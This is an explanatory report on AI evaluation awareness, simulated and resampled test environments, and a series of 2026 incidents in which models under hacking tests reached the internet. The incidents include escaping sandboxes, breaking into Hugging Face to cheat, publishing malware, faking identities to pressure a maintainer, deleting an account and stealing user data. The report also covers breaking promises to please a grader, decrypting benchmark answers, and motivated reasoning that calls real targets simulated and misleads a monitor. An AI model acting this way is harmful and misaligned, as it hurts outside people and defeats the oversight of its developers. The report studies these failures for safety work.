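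An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, also suggests that what a model thinks earns a good score affects its behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a late training version of OpenAI's o3 on different sets of invented documents. One set said the company's leaders valued honesty but the automated grader rewarded finishing the task. The other said the leaders valued finishing the task but the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, although the task required editing it. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both copies tended to follow the grader instead of the leaders.

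### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluators can read what a model writes during a test, including its reasoning, and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test. In the sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence. A mention also doesn't prove that the model acted on the suspicion, since models often raised the possibility and later carried on as if the situation were real.

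Another method is to ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. Evaluators can also show it two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is the test. A model that guessed at random would be right half the time. Both methods measure whether the model can recognise a test when prompted, but it might not do so unprompted.

Souly and colleagues took their transcripts of real use from AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also summarised the tasks in those transcripts and ran them again in their simulator. A model might suspect a test because the surroundings look fake or because the task looks like something only a tester would set, and rerunning real tasks in the simulator separates these two causes.

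When the tasks were the same, the Claude models could hardly tell the simulator from real use. The best of them chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But they could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios, often mentioning the sensitive situation and high stakes in their explanations. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the study, concludes that the simulator mostly solved the problem of fake surroundings but not that of suspicious tasks. The near-chance result therefore applies to ordinary coding, while the finding of no sabotage comes from scenarios that the models could recognise.

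An agent's surroundings can also reveal more than testers expect. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and told it to find out all it could. It inferred that it was in an evaluation, identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information in other ways.

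The researchers told OpenClaw to look for clues, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover but not what agents usually try to discover. Removing every detail from the environment may not keep an agent from recognising a test, because an empty environment is itself a sign of one.

A model can also recognise a test from its content. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified a public web research test while taking it and decrypted the answers. This would make the model look better at research than it is, which is the opposite of what deliberate underperformance would do.

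Models now recognise tests more often than they used to. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) gave recognition rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, listed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

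OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this awareness as part of the question of whether test results apply outside the test. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits that search for failures.

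### More realistic environments

Souly and colleagues at AISI built their simulator on Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. Petri's simulations could be unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so the team copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 compared the two versions and rated the new one less like a test 74% of the time.

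The model running the simulation can also rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model mentions a test. This is a reasonable way to find a more convincing approach, but it could also select runs in which the tested model suspects a test and doesn't say so. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be small with current models. To avoid misleading figures, they separately report results for the final attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts.

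An unusual task can make a model suspect a test even when the simulated environment is realistic. Most models don't yet do the high-stakes work in which sabotage would matter most, so they have good reason to be suspicious when they are given it. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion would matter less if models later met the same tasks in real use, because they would be equally suspicious there. That seems right for a model that acts on the task alone, but a model might instead sabotage the work only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it, and the simulation may never have given it that confidence.

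### Scenarios built from real use

Developers can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented tasks. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026) describes how researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write a reply. Because the earlier messages come from real users, they contain fewer clues that the conversation is a test. They also represent everyday requests much better than a set of tricky prompts.

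Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations, so OpenAI tried using public ones instead. It took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final replies. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour in those replies with its best estimates of the rates in real use. OpenAI warned that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures, because people now use AI differently.

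Both sources, like any log, cover only situations that have already occurred. Replaying conversations works well for predicting common failures after a release, but it provides little evidence about how a model will behave when it first controls something that no earlier model controlled. For agents, someone also has to simulate the results of any new action, which brings back the problem of making the surroundings realistic.

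### Changing a model's internal signals

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's suspicion directly, using a technique called *steering*. They look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and weaken them while the model works. Hobbhahn reported that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of these patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

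This is strong evidence that ordinary tests made the model look better behaved than it would have been if it hadn't suspected a test. But the size of the increase is hard to interpret. The same pattern might help a model notice a forged email or a dishonest request, so suppressing it could cause bad behaviour that has nothing to do with tests. The altered model also differs from the one the company releases.

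A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Hobbhahn warns that fixes may make evaluation awareness less visible instead of less common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, point out that researchers can still study such reasoning directly in current models. If developers trained models not to mention tests, they could lose that evidence without making the tests any more convincing.

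Some researchers hope to measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested with probes, small programs that read its internal activity. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* objects that both probes and written reasoning need checking against data from real use, because a signal found in tests may not mean the same thing outside them. AISI had such data for ordinary coding because its staff use a coding agent every day, but nobody has it for a model that could cause a catastrophe and believes that no one is checking.

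## The 2026 tests that reached real systems, and their simulated re-creations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that models taking hacking tests had attacked real companies or people. The tests were supposed to measure hacking ability without harming anyone outside them. The transcripts of these attacks let researchers compare how a model behaved towards real targets with how it behaves in a simulation of the same events, which is rarely possible.

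### How the models reached the internet

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of its models were taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment. They got out, gained unauthorized internet access, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the test, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), which calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity on its own systems two days earlier and halted its cyber tests.

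Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the mistake came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The incidents were:

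- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that inspect new software in isolation. Mythos 5 also got into one company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
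- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a faulty command kept the test running, and it eventually broke into an outside system.

In AISI's tests, by contrast, the internet access was intentional. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge in a cyber range. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

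In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found that no harm resulted but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Some of the agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe there was no permitted solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because others with correct instructions acted the same way. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

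Meta and Google reported incidents of their own in August and September, so the problem is not confined to one developer's models.

### Why earlier audits gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release audits had found milder versions of the same behaviour. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. But Anthropic acknowledges that its audits did not warn of conduct this severe. They had never tested the conditions in which it occurred, a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, just as the vessel's log doesn't cover pressures above 7.0 bar.

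The audits had also given a faint warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that it could not legitimately complete, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, but now calls the decision a mistake.

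### Running an edited transcript again

Anthropic and AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had been clearer that its targets were real. They couldn't repeat the attacks, so they used *resampling*. Researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, change some of the information in it, and have the model continue it many times. If a run lasts several steps, another AI model simulates the result of each action, so nothing reaches the internet. The researchers compare these runs with runs from the unedited transcript. Any consistent difference in behaviour should come from the edit.

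Anthropic cut one transcript off just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, and added technical signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the share of runs in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them.

Telling the model bluntly that it had reached the public internet, not a replica, worked much better. After reading this statement, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

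Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 needed different information, because it already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part.

| Information added to Opus 4.7's transcript | Runs in which it acted against the real company |
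|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A forceful instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the actions that still occurred after the notice only read information. Opus 4.7 therefore responded to evidence about permission, but evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

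*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. By then the model was working from a summary of what it had done, because the full transcript was too long. The AISI researchers first removed words such as "persona", which described real people as if they were simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope.

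With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. If the runs were independent, that implies a rate of at least 89%, with 95% confidence. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Surprisingly, one line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment when 16 clarifications did not in AISI's. Part of the reason may be where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had received, while AISI put the clarifications in a long summary, after which the model worked for up to 50 turns. AISI's runs also began later in the attack, after Mythos 5 had contacted the project.

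The edited transcript used for resampling already contains the model's earlier decisions, so these experiments show how readily a model stops but reveal little about how often it would start.

Simulated re-creations can, however, show whether a good outcome was lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, about half of such runs would still be continuing the attack after 120 actions.

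When Anthropic edited the same model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### What the models said when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also interrupted Mythos 5 to ask whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. In runs without these questions, the model attacked as often as before.

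Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said real people would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

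If a developer checks a prohibition by asking a model which actions are allowed, the model could therefore answer every question correctly and still break the rule while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without more information about how the developers trained the models.

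When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

### Calling a real target simulated

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and said the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, at least in its simple form, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

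One of its experiments shows why. Researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without any context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% that way. It could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 invalid arguments that models gave that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a project file meant for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent or an invented character. But many human programmers use such assistants, so a real project could easily contain that file. Like the vessel's log in worlds A and B, the file is about equally likely to appear whether the maintainer is real or simulated, so it shouldn't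 change the odds.

Other arguments were circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, that attacking the maintainer was the solution, and that the designers must therefore control the maintainer. It also cited the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic calls it "biased reasoning". Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as an attack went on. An AI judge reviewed what the model had learned during 25 of those attacks and found that, in 18, the new evidence suggested that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise.

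The habit may come partly from training, much of which takes place in simulated environments where "this isn't real" is correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the situation wasn't real. But this became less common as training progressed, and Anthropic did not find a definite cause.

These false statements could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor built around another AI model on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

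### Re-creating the incidents from the beginning

To find out how often models would start such attacks, both organisations built simulations in which a model begins the task afresh. Anthropic gave models capture-the-flag exercises that they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. AISI used 100 invented scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and recorded how far the model went towards attacking an unrelated project. These are the results for the four models that appear in both:

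| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both simulations, but the other figures differ greatly. AISI's column covers only the last stage of an attack, so it leaves out earlier steps such as creating a fake identity. Opus 4.8 did that in 27% of AISI's runs, and Anthropic's definition would count it as severely harmful. Anthropic's simulator is also designed to provoke bad behaviour. A percentage from either simulation therefore means little without its definition and set-up.

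Low scores can also have different causes. In AISI's simulation, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. Opus 5.5's outputs mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly mentioned practical obstacles. A more skilled version of GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles, so its score of zero is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

Anthropic also re-created a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that version in environments that encouraged it to exploit flaws in task scoring. This result is evidence that such training can make an attack more likely. It doesn't show whether the simulation would have predicted the original incident, because Anthropic did not test OpenAI's models.

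### When the model is right that it is a simulation

A model's claim that "this is only a simulation", which is false in a real incident, becomes true in a re-creation. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, Mythos 5 described at least part of the environment as fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but dismissed the people or organisations it met as bots or actors.

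As with evaluation awareness, the overall rate of harmful behaviour depends on how often the model concludes that its targets are fake. Suppose a model calls its targets fake in 90% of simulated runs, behaves harmfully in 90% of those, and never does so in the others, so that it behaves harmfully in 81% of all simulated runs. The rate in real environments would be 9% if the model wrongly called only 10% of them fake, but still 81% if it called 90% of them fake.

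The incident suggests that Mythos 5 can hold to the wrong conclusion despite strong evidence, so its 82% figure can't simply be dismissed as harmless play in a simulation. In the resampling experiments, Mythos 5 often went ahead after acknowledging that its target might be real, so it isn't safe to assume that a model does no harm when it thinks its targets may be real.

The problem is worse for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported in September that the model carried out these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and nobody knows what it would have done if it had believed they were real.

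Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says that nothing is real. Models also make such statements outside tests. OpenAI found them in 0.76% of its internal use of one model.

### Comparing the simulations with the incidents

The AISI incident allows a rough comparison of real and simulated rates. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 real runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). In AISI's simulation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The two models ranked in the same order in the simulation, but both had higher rates, even though the simulated rates include only the final stage of an attack and the real ones include any unsanctioned action.

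This is weak support for the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's real rate rests on one run, so it could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. The real runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also designed the simulation after studying the incident, so we would expect it to bring out similar behaviour. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they used a simulation to predict how a new model would behave and then compared the prediction with records of its real work.

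Anthropic's 82% and the rate in the real record measure different things. Its first search of the real record found six harmful runs among 141,000, or about one in 23,500. Those runs involved many tasks and models, while the simulation always presented a task with no permitted solution. The simulation estimates how a model behaves under such conditions, but Anthropic says it doesn't know how often they arise in real use.

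### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they interpret the improvement differently.

Anthropic thinks better training is probably responsible. It has removed flawed training tasks and added more that reward a model for stopping. To test the effect, researchers continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these tasks. They scored its reasoning for bias in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

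Järviniemi and colleagues accept that training may have helped but say that they can't separate its effect from that of evaluation awareness. In their simulation, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. The more recent Claude models mentioned this much more often.

Anthropic's comparison is the best evidence that training matters, because both versions of the model came from the same starting point. But it took place entirely in simulation, and the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising tests. Measuring evaluation awareness in both versions would help to show whether this explains the difference between them.

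The improvement was also uneven. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay at the point where Mythos 5 had decided to publish its malicious software, but it almost never declined at the point where the internal research model began attacking outside systems. A developer who tested only the first case would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

### Safer tests and the realism they give up

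On 1 October, UK AISI announced that it could resume most of the testing it had paused. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access and introduced monitoring during tests and a review of how it designs them. Testers now have to justify giving a model internet access. UK AISI also promised to check that every task can be solved by the intended route, which would remove one of the conditions that seem to have encouraged the attacks.

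Anthropic has added its re-creations to the tests it runs before releasing a model, and plans longer tests, impossible tasks and tests with several agents. Its new monitors stop a run if a model probes the edge of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must meet security requirements before they can test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

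These precautions make the tests less like real attacks. A criminal can download any tool and contact anyone, while a model with restricted access may fail because it couldn't get something an attacker would have. In that case, its score is weaker evidence of the most it could do. A monitor that stops a run at the first forbidden step prevents harm, but the testers don't learn what would have happened next.

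Testers can replace the internet with a copy, but an imperfect copy makes it easier for the model to recognise the test. The test would then be safe, but testers couldn't interpret the results, as with GPT-6 Astra. The loss of realism is still clearly worth accepting for the most capable models, because open internet access puts people at risk who never agreed to take part, and testers can study many separate skills without it.

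Anthropic and AISI were both investigating failures in tests they had run or commissioned, so outside review is particularly valuable. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, covering how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Under the initial eight-week agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts so that METR can check AISI's conclusions about Mythos 5.
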